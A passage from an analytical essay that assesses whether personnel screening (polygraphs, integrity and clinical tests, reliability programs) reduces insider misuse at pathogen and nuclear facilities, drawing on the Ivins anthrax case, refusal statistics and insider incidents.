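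Researchers have studied the polygraph far more. It records blood pressure, pulse, breathing and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, and an examiner judges from the recordings whether the person is lying. The main scientific problem is that things other than lying cause the same responses. A truthful person may react strongly for fear of not being believed. The National Research Council's polygraph study cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatized groups, and truthful people already under suspicion, may produce results that look deceptive.

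The council based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies, all about specific incidents and most using mock crimes. In such a study, the person knows exactly what they are lying about. An employee in a screening test has to answer a much vaguer question, such as whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person, and an honest employee might not be sure. Testing a job applicant also requires inferring what they might do in the future from what they did in the past, and the two could be quite different. Only one field study gave direct evidence on the accuracy of pre-employment screening, and the council considered it flawed.

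The council concluded that when polygraphs were used to investigate specific incidents, they performed "well above chance, though well below perfection" among people without training in how to beat them. A spy may have had that training. People can use mental or physical effort to change every response the machine measures, and some methods of doing so have worked in laboratories. The people a security agency most wants to catch have the best reasons, and perhaps the best resources, to learn these methods.

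The council decided that the polygraph wasn't accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees, and its 2009 committee on select agents agreed. The evidence on polygraphs still mostly concerns mock crimes. The committee also cited a more recent review that found too little good research to support using brain imaging or similar technologies to detect lies. The Energy Department, whose laboratories had prompted the polygraph study, later reduced its polygraph program from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

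### Integrity and personality tests

Integrity tests are questionnaires about honesty and dependability. Some contain direct questions about whether a person has stolen from an employer, how common they think theft is and how severely they would punish it. Others are more like ordinary personality tests, with questions about thrill-seeking, hostility or trouble with authority.

These tests have the best record of predicting bad behavior at work. The National Research Council cited several reviews that found they could predict theft, absenteeism and other counterproductive conduct, and they also predict job performance. But the council found no research comparing test results with the kinds of misconduct that matter in national security.

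The council wasn't convinced that a test for identifying ordinary thieves would also identify someone who would take a pathogen. It might, since people who break one workplace rule are more likely to break others. But I think the council's doubt is reasonable, because a technician who would help a friend steal a microscope might refuse to help steal anthrax, and a committed terrorist might never have stolen anything.

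Clinical personality tests screen for mental disorders. One of the most common is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which dates from the 1930s. Employers use it to assess police officers, pilots and nuclear power plant staff. Psychologists interpret a person's answers by comparing them with those of reference groups. Good practice is to combine it with other tests and methods of assessment.

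According to NSABB, a set of psychological tests can often detect major mental illness but is less likely to detect subtler problems. The board thought identifying someone with malevolent intent was extremely difficult, if not impossible. Proper testing would also require interviews, complete medical records and regular retesting, which most universities aren't equipped to manage.

Even a perfect test for mental illness might not pick out a would-be terrorist. The National Research Council cited a 2004 review of research on the psychology of terrorism, which Borum wrote for an American intelligence agency. The review found that mental illness was typically not a critical factor in terrorist behavior, and was no more common among imprisoned terrorists than in the general population. Classic psychopaths are also unlikely recruits, because terrorists usually feel attached to a cause and to other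 people, and some are prepared to die for them.

This evidence comes mostly from people with a cause, so it may not fit every insider. *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019), a paper about the systems that control nuclear weapons, includes a separate category of people who act for personal reasons that may involve mental illness, substance abuse or a personality disturbance. A clinical test is more likely to detect these people, but the base-rate problem still applies because most people with the same diagnosis will never harm anyone.

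### The behavioral screen at the National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses a behavioral screen in its high-containment laboratories. These laboratories operate at biosafety level 3, which covers pathogens that can cause lethal disease and may spread through the air, or level 4, which covers the most dangerous pathogens, generally those with no approved vaccine or treatment.

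NIH's *Biological Surety Program* requires enrollment not just for scientists but also for laboratory technicians, maintenance and engineering staff, safety officers, administrators who can enter restricted areas, and emergency workers who may have to go inside. Clinical psychologists and occupational health professionals evaluate each person's mental health stability, stress tolerance, decision-making and reliability for the work. They repeat the evaluation periodically and may do it early if a person changes jobs, develops a health problem or behaves in a worrying way.

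NIH says that the program protects national security partly by reducing the risk of human error, impaired health and behavioral health problems. This is mainly a safety goal. NSABB likewise found that psychological assessments at level 4 laboratories were typically aimed at biosafety. Someone who panics inside a sealed suit could expose themselves or a colleague to Ebola, and a psychologist who asks beforehand how they cope with stress may be able to prevent that. It is much less clear whether the same interview would reveal a calm, capable person who plans to steal a sample.

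Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, who included staff from the Army's main biodefense laboratory and an NIH facility, described a more ambitious purpose for screening. In *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (2012), they wrote that laboratories designed their behavioral screens to identify workers whose behavior could threaten a nation's safety, and to learn what workers thought about laboratory safety and personnel reliability. They reported that medical and behavioral screening generally took one to two months, and sometimes longer. They did not show that the screens could achieve these purposes.

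More recent work outside biology has the same weakness. Schouten's 2019 paper discusses tools that analyze people's language or behavior to build a profile of a malicious insider, and concludes that their efficacy "has yet to be proven." In 2018, Indonesia's national nuclear agency tried a human reliability program at a research reactor, with a team that included psychologists, medical staff and security experts. According to *Preventing and countering insider threats and radicalism in an Indonesian research reactor*, the team added an indicator meant to counter radicalism and extremism, then used the program's own indicators to measure employees' reliability. This doesn't test whether those indicators predict misuse.

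### Do spies and terrorists show signs before they are hired?

Screening before employment can only work if there is already something to find. Research on spies suggests that there often isn't, or that many harmless applicants share it.

The most detailed figures come from Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), a study from a Defense Department research center that covers about 170 US citizens who spied between 1947 and 2007. The National Research Council and Schouten both rely on it. Among those who began before 1980, 47% spied only for money. That share rose to 74% among those who began in the 1980s, then fell to 7% among those who began from 1990 onwards, 57% of whom acted solely from divided loyalties. An agency that had designed its screening around the money-motivated spies of the 1980s would have been looking for the wrong motive ten years later.

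The recent percentages call for some caution because that 7% was a single person, which means the group had only about 14 people. Money also remained one of several motives in many of the later cases, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

In older research on other insider crimes, money was again the main motive. Hoffman and colleagues examined 62 insider crimes in other industries for a 1990 report to the Energy Department. Schouten reports that financial motives drove 85% of the insiders who conspired with outsiders, 92% of those who conspired with other insiders and 68% of those who acted alone. Most of the remaining lone insiders acted from emotional disturbance, including anger at their employer. These figures may have little bearing on biological weapons, because misusing a pathogen, unlike bank fraud, usually isn't an obvious way to make money.

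A background check would reveal some of the warning signs. After 1990, 58% of the spies in Herbig's study had relatives or close friends overseas, and half had foreign business or professional connections. But science is an international profession. Suppose 30% of evaluators have relatives or close friends abroad, an invented figure that may be low. If 58% of the dangerous ones do too, an applicant with such ties poses a risk of about 2 in 10,000, up from 1 in 10,000. An employer that rejected everyone with foreign ties would lose 150 of its 500 evaluators and still miss about two-fifths of the dangerous ones.

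Timing is an even bigger problem. Schouten cites a typology of insiders that includes infiltrators, staff whom outsiders recruit, employees who contact a terrorist group themselves, and employees who develop terrorist motives and act alone. The last two groups may have had no such plan when they applied. Schouten also cites several government studies suggesting that insiders more often develop their motives after joining. In a third of Herbig's cases, a good or bad life event triggered the spying within six to eight months, so a background check five years earlier could not have found the event.

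The Army scientist Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI held responsible for the anthrax letters, was also a longtime employee by the time of the attacks.

The evidence about behavior after hiring is more encouraging. The National Research Council concluded that spontaneous attacks are rare, and that most attackers move gradually from idea to action and give signals along the way. Schouten cites a study by Keeney and colleagues (2005) of 49 cases of computer sabotage. In 97% of them, managers or coworkers had noticed worrying behavior beforehand.

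The signs may be very sensitive, but the researchers started with sabotage and looked backwards. To judge how useful the signs are, we also need to know how many people behave the same way and sabotage nothing. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 10% of harmless staff worry their colleagues in a given year. If 1 in 10,000 staff is dangerous, then only about 1 in 1,000 of those who worry their colleagues is dangerous. Such behavior is therefore weak evidence of danger, though it may still be a good reason to ask whether someone needs help. The council preferred this response to automatically excluding people who show signs of trouble.

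Colleagues also have to speak up. Schouten describes a survey at a large energy organization in which Bell and colleagues found that people were less likely to intervene if the person concerned was senior to them, if they doubted that their report would stay confidential or if they didn't know how to make one. The main barriers were that people weren't sure they had understood what they saw and didn't know what to do about it.

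### What a weak test can still do

Defenders of screening can accept nearly all of this and still want the tests, because even an inaccurate test may deter dangerous applicants or lead employees to make admissions. The National Research Council's polygraph study accepted, based on field reports and indirect scientific evidence, that polygraphs probably had some value for both purposes. It added that tests which fail very few people might still deter violations and prompt admissions, though they would miss most serious offenders who kept quiet.

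I think this is the best argument for weak tests, but it depends on people believing that the tests work. Anyone who reads the council's findings has less reason to fear the tests, and a serious adversary is more likely to read them than a nervous graduate student is. The admissions may also be minor. For example, someone asked about espionage may admit to leaving a classified document on a desk, which is useful to know but doesn't identify a spy.

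The same belief can do harm if the institution shares it. The council warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax other security measures. The 2009 study quotes a similar example about integrity tests from the professional society for industrial psychologists: a company that starts testing applicants for honesty may remove its security cameras, and theft may then go up.

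A weak test can also help identify who needs closer examination. Doctors often use a cheap test to decide who should get a more accurate one. The council recommended that if an agency uses polygraphs at all, it should treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for a personnel decision. It added that no accurate follow-up test exists for the polygraph, so the agency has to rely on ordinary investigation. The council saw good theoretical reasons to expect a combination of methods to work better than a single one, but it found no serious research on this.

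Suppose, to use invented figures, that a follow-up investigation correctly identifies 80% of the dangerous people it examines and wrongly suspects 5% of the harmless ones. In the polygraph example, it would clear all but about 80 of the 1,598 loyal employees who failed and keep 6 of the 8 spies under suspicion, so about 1 suspect in 14 would be a spy. An agency could reasonably spend more time on this group.

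For the 500 evaluators at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the second stage would reduce the number of harmless people flagged from 80 to 4. The chance that any given person still flagged was dangerous would be only about 1 in 125. Even that estimate assumes that errors in the two stages are independent. A person who fails a polygraph because they are anxious may also seem evasive to an investigator, so the second stage could clear fewer harmless people than estimated.

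## Would screening have stopped the 2001 anthrax letters?

The anthrax letters shaped biological screening in the United States more than any other event. In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two senators and several media organizations. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), at least 22 people contracted anthrax, half by inhaling spores and half through the skin. Five died: a photo editor in Florida, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. Ten thousand others took antibiotics as a precaution.

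The FBI concluded that the letters, which read as if Islamist terrorists had written them, came from an insider named Bruce Ivins. Ivins was a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years at the Army's main biodefense laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He died by suicide on July 29, 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. No court tested the evidence, so any argument that screening would have stopped him rests on a conclusion that people still dispute.

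### The dispute over who sent the letters

The government's case against Ivins starts with genetic analysis by FBI scientists, who by 2007 had traced the anthrax in the letters to a flask of spores that he had made and looked after. Investigators then ruled out everyone else with access to the flask. They also found that Ivins had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, which he didn't usually do and couldn't explain. His vaccine program was in trouble before the attacks and recovered afterwards. The letters went into a mailbox outside an office of a college sorority that had obsessed him for decades.

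None of this shows that he mailed the letters. The Washington Post reported that investigators could not place him in Princeton, New Jersey, on the days the letters were mailed there (reprinted in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal*, 2008).

In 2011, a National Research Council panel reviewed the FBI's laboratory science and concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not prove that Ivins was the sender, according to KUNC's *Report Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011). One reason, according to a passage quoted in emptywheel's *FBI Stalkers Are Likely Bioterrorists* (2011), a blog post critical of the FBI, is that the flask was not the immediate source of the spores in the letters. If they did derive from it, someone must have grown more from a sample. This fits the Justice Department's account, which calls the flask the "parent material." The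 genetic evidence therefore could not single out one person among those who could have obtained a sample, and investigators had to identify the sender by other means. The council did not assess the behavioral evidence, so its review did not settle whether Ivins was guilty.

Ruling out the other suspects also required knowing who had access. In 2002, a team from Sandia National Laboratories found conflicting lists of authorized staff at Fort Detrick and described "perceived chaos in the personnel system," according to PBS's *Secret Reports With Security Spotty Many Had Access to Anthrax*. The team also said the laboratory had little ability to detect a worker removing a small amount. The Justice Department replied that the FBI had investigated everyone with even theoretical access to the spores.

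The circumstantial case against Ivins is substantial, but it isn't proof. The evidence that the anthrax came from a laboratory is stronger. Scientists isolated the strain used in the letters in Texas in 1981 and sent it to Fort Detrick, and nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of it. So even someone who thinks the FBI blamed the wrong person has good reason to worry about insiders.

### The panel that read the psychiatric records

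In July 2009, a federal judge authorized the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel to examine Ivins's mental health and look for lessons that might prevent future attacks, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case* (2011). The panel's nine members could read psychiatric records that the Justice Department had obtained by court order but left out of its public summary. They published a redacted report in March 2011.

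The panel concluded that the attacks could have been anticipated and prevented. ABC News' *Report 2001 Anthrax Attacks Preventable* quotes the panel's finding that information about disqualifying behavior was "readily available in the medical record" to anyone who pursued it. Ivins had left important facts out of his security clearance applications. He had also signed waivers that let the Army see his medical records, but Army investigators neither reviewed the additional records nor followed up on conflicting information (ABC News, 2011). The panel's 14 recommendations included closer scrutiny of medical records and mandatory consent to their release for anyone seeking a clearance (The Washington Times, 2011).

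The panel also went beyond screening, saying that Ivins was "psychologically disposed to undertake the mailings" and that his history added considerable circumstantial evidence of his guilt. These conclusions deserve more caution because the members never met Ivins, who died before they began. Their chairman, the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, had also been an FBI consultant during the investigation, and The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* reported that he had proposed the panel. The Hospitalist noted that ethical guidelines warn psychologists against such dual roles because they can bias an opinion. But the panel did not try to apply a "bioterrorist profile," and none of its members believed that one exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012).

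Reading Ivins's records could have prevented the attacks only if he was guilty, but the finding that the Army left them unread does not depend on his guilt.

### What people knew, and which checks applied

*Anthrax Case Puts Focus On Security Clearances* (Shapiro, 2008) reported that Fort Detrick worried little about limiting access to anthrax when Ivins arrived. A vaccine researcher there told Shapiro that the emphasis was on creating an open research institution. Over the next 28 years, the checks became stricter and the warnings more serious, but few of the warnings reached anyone who could remove him from the laboratory.

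| Date | What happened | Who knew | Checks at the time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | A psychiatrist treated Ivins, then a graduate student | The psychiatrist | He had not yet joined the Army laboratory | ABC News |
| About 1980 | The laboratory hired him | His employer | Few limits on access to anthrax | Shapiro |
| 2000 | He told a counselor that he had mixed poison and taken it to a young woman's soccer match | The counselor, who told the police and his former psychiatrist | Regular background checks and yearly medical screening | USAF Counterproliferation Center |
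| 2000 | He wrote of "delusional" thoughts | Two women he had worked with | The same | Department of Justice |
| June 2001 | His antidepressant prescription doubled | Presumably his doctor | The same | Department of Justice |
| September and October 2001 | He worked alone at night before both mailings | Apparently nobody who questioned it | The same | Department of Justice |
| April 2004 | An FBI agent went with him into the laboratory to seize the flask | The FBI | Reliability program | USAF Counterproliferation Center |
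| November 1, 2007 | The FBI searched his home, and the Army ended his laboratory access | The FBI and the Army | Reliability program | Department of Justice; USAF Counterproliferation Center |
| July 2008 | He threatened in group therapy to kill coworkers | Therapists and then the FBI | He no longer had laboratory access | Department of Justice |

Ivins was not in a personnel reliability program when the letters were mailed. His laboratory adopted the Army's biological surety program in 2003, according to *Many Had Access to Anthrax at Fort Detrick Because of Spotty Security* (2014), a repost of the PBS article. The Army required Ivins to enroll in the reliability program after the attacks, so he probably joined around 2003. Because the laboratory had no such program at the time of the attacks, they can't show that one fails to prevent misuse.

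Ivins then kept his access for roughly four more years, although doctors had prescribed him antidepressants, antipsychotics and anti-anxiety drugs at various times between 2000 and 2006. The program required participants to report taking even cold medicine, and coworkers who failed to report abnormal behavior risked losing their clearances. A laboratory spokeswoman could not explain how his troubles had gone unnoticed for so long.

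Accounts differ on when and why Ivins lost his access. The Army gives the date as November 1, 2007. Early press reports gave July 10, 2008, the day after his threats in group therapy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Army Issues New Regulations on "Biological Surety"* (2008). Reporters may have confused the loss of his laboratory access with a later ban from the site, since he spent the months in between on desk duty.

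The laboratory would not say why he lost access, citing medical privacy. Schouten, who also served on the behavioral panel, attributes it to a series of safety violations. Former colleagues believed it was connected to the FBI investigation, and the timing supports them, because the Army acted on the same day that agents searched his house. The reliability program may have contributed, but there is little sign that it found the problem by itself.

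The FBI may also have had a reason to leave him in place. A lawyer who handles clearance cases suggested that agents might not have wanted to alert their suspect by starting a formal review. Federal prosecutors said they told the laboratory about their concerns when the investigation began to focus on Ivins, but they did not say when that was. He may therefore have stayed in place for some of those four years because investigators chose to leave him there, as well as because screening failed.

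### Could the records have barred him?

The best evidence that better screening would have worked is that it might have taken little effort. NTI's *Risky Business*, an account of a talk by Schouten, reports that Ivins put question marks next to questions about depression and multiple personality disorder on his clearance forms, and nobody asked him what he meant. His therapists sent letters that should have raised concern, but officials never read them because they were long and hard to decipher. A psychiatrist who treated him in the late 1990s called him the "scariest" patient he had ever known, according to a Los Angeles Times passage quoted in emptywheel's *Who Is Rehashing the Shrinks 4 Hire Report on Bruce Ivins* (2011).

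The poison was the most alarming warning sign. It's hard to imagine an official reading the counselor's account and leaving Ivins in charge of anthrax. Losing his access would also have mattered, because few people could make spores as pure as those in the letters, and even he would have needed a specialized laboratory. If he was the sender, removing him in 2000 would probably have prevented the attacks.

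But most kinds of screening would not have found that account. The poison came 20 years after he was hired, so a check before hiring would have missed it, though it could have turned up his psychiatric treatment in 1978, and perhaps worse. A therapist later told a court that his homicidal threats and plans dated back to graduate school, but an investigator in 1980 would have learned of them only if somebody had written them down and released the notes.

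The Security Risk Assessment, which did not yet exist in 2001, would probably have passed him too. It does not exclude people for seeking treatment voluntarily, and nothing in the published accounts suggests he had a disqualifying conviction. When he bought handguns in 2005, the Maryland State Police ran a background check and approved the sale. The first event that might have disqualified him was his involuntary psychiatric commitment in July 2008, a few weeks before he died.

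A repeat investigation that included Ivins's medical records had the best chance of stopping the attacks, but only if it came at the right time. Ivins spoke to the counselor about 15 months before the attacks. If the Army had reinvestigated him every five years, a review would have had only about a 1 in 4 chance of falling in that period. The odds of catching him in time would be better if his records from the late 1990s were alarming enough on their own. Annual reviews of the records would have improved those odds far more.

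### Do the warnings look clear only in hindsight?

The panel opened the files already knowing whom the FBI blamed, and that knowledge makes odd details look more sinister. Most of what people at the laboratory could see was common, such as stress about work, trouble at home and a period of late nights. When Ivins died, about 14,000 people had approval to work with select agents. If one in ten of them took antidepressants (an invented figure), a rule against the drugs would have removed 1,400 people. According to FAS, the Army's revised regulations, dated the day before Ivins died, listed arrogance, inflexibility and mood swings among potentially disqualifying traits. A strict official could find those traits in many successful scientists.

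The investigation shows how easily suspicion can fall on the wrong person. For years the FBI pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill. He had once had almost unrestricted access to the same strain at Fort Detrick, he seemed to know how an attack by mail would work, and in 2001 he had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic used against anthrax, which he was taking for a persistent infection. The FBI eventually excluded him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask, and in 2008 the government agreed to pay him $5.8 million. Willman (2008) reported in *Anthrax scientist Bruce Ivins slipped under the radar because of FBI obsession* that agents overlooked early clues about Ivins while they concentrated on Hatfill. An employer would have had far less information than the FBI.

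Ivins's colleagues also disagreed about what they had seen. Jeffrey Adamovicz, a former supervisor, said that neither he nor the supervisors before and after him had ever heard of these problems. Saathoff thought that Ivins had hidden his obsessions by leading "a parallel life." But one colleague called him a "manic basket case," and another remembered him crying openly at his desk. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage*, Bunn and Sagan (2018) write that subordinates reported his bizarre behavior and said they were afraid of him, but nobody acted. Bunn and Sagan suggest that he had been eccentric for so long that the organization had stopped noticing.

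The poison would have been alarming on the day he described it, so hindsight is a poor objection to acting on it. The objection is stronger against a screen based on diagnoses, prescriptions or moods, which would flag many harmless people. The counselor recognized the danger and told two parties, but the information apparently never reached the laboratory. Frightened subordinates also told someone, but their report led to no action. The main failure was in sharing and acting on information that people already had.

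Privacy rules would have made it hard to share what Ivins told his therapists, and he cared about his privacy. In July 2000 he agreed to take part in a case study only if it was anonymous, because he didn't want to see a headline about a "paranoid man" working with anthrax. If he had expected the Army to read the counselor's notes, he might never have mentioned the poison. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Lessons not learned* criticized most writing on pathogen research for ignoring the view that aggressive monitoring of scientists' mental health could have prevented the mailings. Perhaps it could have, but it might also have left less in the records to find.

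### What one case can show about screening

If the FBI was right, the case shows that a respected scientist with a clearance and decades of service can carry out an attack. A single case can't show how often that happens, or how many harmless scientists a stricter rule would exclude for each attack it prevented.

The Ivins case is also a weak basis for designing a screening test. Schouten wrote in 2019 that investigators had never determined Ivins's specific motives, and suggested several possibilities, from restoring his status at work to profiting from a vaccine patent. A screen for ideology or debt might have missed all of them.

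The case is more useful for finding faults in a particular system, because an institution can fix those without settling who mailed the letters. The Army didn't follow up on the answers to its mental health questions or read the medical records it had permission to see. An employer can check for the same fault with little effort by picking a few personnel files at random and asking who read each document and what they did about it.

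## Do reliability programs reduce insider misuse in practice?

An unread personnel file can show that a program failed with one person. To find out whether reliability programs reduce insider misuse overall, researchers would have to compare places with a program to places without one. The published figures mostly count how many people the programs turn away or remove instead.

### What a good test would need

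Ideally, researchers would take similar facilities, with similar materials and physical security, and introduce a reliability program at a randomly chosen half. They would need a reliable count of misuse at every site and would have to wait for enough incidents to tell a real difference from luck.

That wait could be very long. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people in the United States were approved to work with select agents, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates this work. Suppose half of them were in a reliability program. Suppose also, to use invented figures, that 1 person in 10,000 misuses their access each year without a program, and that a program halves this rate. The two groups together would then produce about two incidents every three years. Researchers would need roughly 70 incidents to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference,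 so the study would take about a century.

A year with no misuse among those 8,902 people would also be weak evidence, because the true annual rate of misuse could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 3,000.

Facilities with and without reliability programs are also hard to compare. The military's nuclear program is meant to cover everyone with access to the weapons, so there is no unscreened group for comparison. In biology, some laboratories run full programs and others rely on lighter checks, but NSABB noted that the full programs are mostly at federal facilities already used to strict oversight. If an Army laboratory had less misuse than a university, the cause might be its fences and guards rather than its reliability program.

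Comparing the same facilities before and after a reform has a similar problem, because several changes are usually made at once. Before 2001, the federal rules on select agents mostly covered shipping. Within a few years, regulators had introduced the Security Risk Assessment together with requirements for inventories, staff training and tighter physical security. If misuse fell afterwards, nobody could tell which change caused it.

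Misuse is also difficult to count. Bunn and Sagan point out in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that nuclear operators routinely share reports of safety incidents but have no comparable system for security incidents. In some thefts of nuclear material, nobody knew anything was missing. Secrecy can keep even official advisers from learning what happened. When the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) judged the evidence for reliability programs in 2009, nobody had briefed it on what the anthrax investigation had found about personnel reliability.

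Better monitoring can also make a program look worse, because a laboratory that starts noticing thefts it used to miss will count more of them even if the true number is falling. By contrast, people the program deters from applying for a job don't appear in the figures.

### Refusals and removals

A low refusal rate is weak evidence of whether screening works. By 2009, only 192 of 31,349 applications had been refused under the Security Risk Assessment. According to the National Research Council, this could mean that the check was too lenient, or that institutions had already screened out unsuitable people. NSABB favored the second explanation and credited institutions with doing "an extremely effective job."

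The council declined to choose because nobody knew how many high-risk people had applied. If there were 200, a check that refused 192 people could have caught nearly all of them, but only if the people it refused were the high-risk ones. If there were 2,000, it missed at least nine in ten.

In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals and refused 18 people, or about 0.4%, according to the newest annual report in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*. Four of the 18 appealed and none won, whereas 22 of the 58 people who had appealed by 2009 succeeded. Between 2015 and 2023, the program refused 10 to 30 people a year. Approvals now last three years, down from five.

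The reasons for the 18 refusals were:

- unlawful presence in the United States (7 people)
- a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison (6)
- unlawful drug use (3)
- a formal mental-health judgment (1)
- an indictment for a serious crime (1)

None of the 18 refusals in 2024 was for suspected terrorism or working for a foreign power. So the check mainly enforced immigration law and kept out people with criminal records or drug problems that year. Some of the people refused might have misused a pathogen, but the figures contain no evidence of this.

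According to the same report, the Federal Select Agent Program notified the FBI of 14 matters in 2024, which gives a rough count of security problems. None was a theft, and nine were losses. One laboratory later found its missing material, and the program attributed the other eight losses to poor record-keeping. This is somewhat reassuring, but an inventory may not reveal that someone has taken a tiny sample of a living organism.

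The nuclear programs remove far more people. The table shows some of the Defense Department's annual totals from 1975 to 1990, which Abrams (1991) collected in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*.

| Year | People in the program | Permanently removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1982 | 105,288 | 5,210 | 4.9% |
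| 1985 | 101,598 | 3,293 | 3.2% |
| 1988 | 82,736 | 2,294 | 2.8% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Over the 16 years, the department removed about 66,000 people. Drug abuse accounted for 30% of the removals, and mental, physical or character traits for another 20%. Courts martial, serious convictions and contempt for authority made up 16%, poor attitude or motivation 15%, alcohol abuse 11% and negligence 8%.

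The reasons for removal changed over time. By 1988, drugs and alcohol accounted for only about 17% of removals, according to *Nuclear Weapons Surety* (1989), an annual report to the president by the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy. More than 65% were for physical conditions or behavior patterns incompatible with nuclear work. Someone with a physical condition may be trustworthy, so the total number of removals overstates how many people the program found unreliable.

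The 1990 figures show that commanders removed 1,900 people from the nuclear forces over the course of a year, some of them for lacking motivation. Abrams concluded from this that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the forces at any one time. That doesn't follow, because the number of unreliable people who stayed could have been higher or lower.

We also can't tell how much misuse the removals prevented. If, to invent a figure, 1 in 10,000 of the 66,000 people removed would otherwise have misused a nuclear weapon, the program prevented six or seven incidents, any of which could have been catastrophic. If the figure was 1 in a million, it probably prevented none.

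These figures are more than 30 years old. The rules in U.S. Department of Defense (2015) include a recommended format for an annual status report, so the department has presumably kept collecting them.

### Incidents among people with approved access

According to Bunn and Sagan, insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In 1992, Leonid Smirnov stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant where he had long been a trusted employee. In 1998, a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms, which might have been enough for a bomb. Insiders have also committed sabotage. About 30 years before Bunn and Sagan wrote, an insider set off explosives on the steel lid of a reactor vessel, apparently to send a message to management.

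These clear cases of insider misuse show why an institution can't rely on keeping outsiders out, but they are much weaker evidence about reliability programs. An insider has, by definition, passed whatever screening there was, so a list of insider thefts contains only a program's failures. It is also unclear what checks the Russian thieves had faced. Abrams could find no written description of how the Soviet Union screened its nuclear personnel.

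In the cases Abrams described at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, by contrast, all four people had been certified under the American program. The base had about 1,700 nuclear weapons and 1,024 certified staff.

In January 1989, an 18-year-old Marine killed himself on duty in a guard tower at the Bangor base's weapons facility. In July, a missile technician from the submarine Alaska murdered an elderly couple whose advertisement he had answered. In August, police arrested a commander for stabbing two people to death. He had served at Bangor but was then running a reserve unit in Portland, Oregon. The following January, a technician from the submarine Michigan shot and killed two crew members and a pawnshop clerk, then killed himself.

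These cases show that the program failed at its immediate task of keeping unreliable people away from nuclear weapons. The two technicians held critical positions, so they could help launch a missile. None of the four people misused a weapon, however, so the cases don't show that the program failed to prevent insider misuse.

Nobody can launch a missile alone, and the other safeguards were there for exactly this kind of failure, as defenders could fairly point out. But this supports the other safeguards rather than the screening. The four cases also can't establish an incident rate for the whole program, because Bangor had unusually many incidents in one year and a typical base presumably had fewer.

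Sharif Mobley did maintenance work and carried supplies at five American nuclear power plants from 2002 to 2008. He had unescorted access, though not to the most sensitive areas. In 2010, Yemeni authorities arrested him for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda, and he allegedly shot a guard while trying to escape. Bunn and Sagan report no misuse of his access at the plants. The case shows that someone with violent sympathies can work at nuclear sites for years, but not that he would have attacked one.

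| Case | Status | Misuse of the protected asset? | Earlier warning signs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium theft in Russia, 1992 | Trusted employee | Yes | None until long after he was hired | Bunn and Sagan |
| Attempted uranium theft in Russia, 1998 | Group of insiders | Yes, attempted | Not reported | Bunn and Sagan |
| Marine guard at Bangor, 1989 | Certified | No | Colleagues knew | Abrams |
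| Technician on the Alaska, 1989 | Certified | No | Navy found no screening problems | Abrams |
| Reserve commander, 1989 | Certified | No | Recent reviews found none | Abrams |
| Technician on the Michigan, 1990 | Certified | No | Colleagues knew | Abrams |
| Sharif Mobley, 2002–2008 | Unescorted access to nuclear plants | None reported | Colleagues knew | Bunn and Sagan |

Some insiders misuse their access only because someone forces them to. In 2004, thieves in Northern Ireland needed two bank managers' cooperation to open a vault, so they kidnapped the managers' families. They stole £26 million. Bunn and Sagan point out that no background check or monitoring can stop people from acting to protect their families.

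### Why warnings go unreported

In several of these cases, people around them had noticed alarming behavior. The Marine at Bangor had talked about killing himself, pushed a needle and thread through his arms and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier who died in Vietnam. The technician from the Michigan drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and told people he was a trained assassin. None of this reached anyone who could take them off nuclear duty.

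GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) discusses the same two men. The Marine's colleagues told investigators that they hadn't reported him because he was always "joking around." The Navy concluded that the program's continuing evaluation had clearly failed in the technician's case, and was seriously concerned about people's reluctance to inform on their colleagues. A senior Defense Department official also told GAO that reports from peers rarely helped alert supervisors to a problem.

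According to that official, the program's rules didn't require people to report their colleagues at the time, but the department was about to add that requirement. So the Bangor cases can't show how well a program works when reporting is mandatory. But Mobley's case suggests that requiring people to report isn't enough. He called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and warned fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behavior, but apparently none of his fellow union members reported him.

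In a study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, 97% of the insiders had already worried a supervisor or coworker, but their employers ignored the behavior. Because the study covers only insiders who did misuse their systems, it can't show how often such worries are justified. It does suggest that silence isn't the only problem, since many organizations do little with the warnings they have.

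The most detailed account of how this happens concerns Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. He used a gun, not any dangerous material he had been trusted with, so this was not insider misuse of the kind that reliability programs are meant to prevent. He had defended suicide bombers to colleagues and supervisors for years. Bunn and Sagan give several reasons why nobody stopped him:

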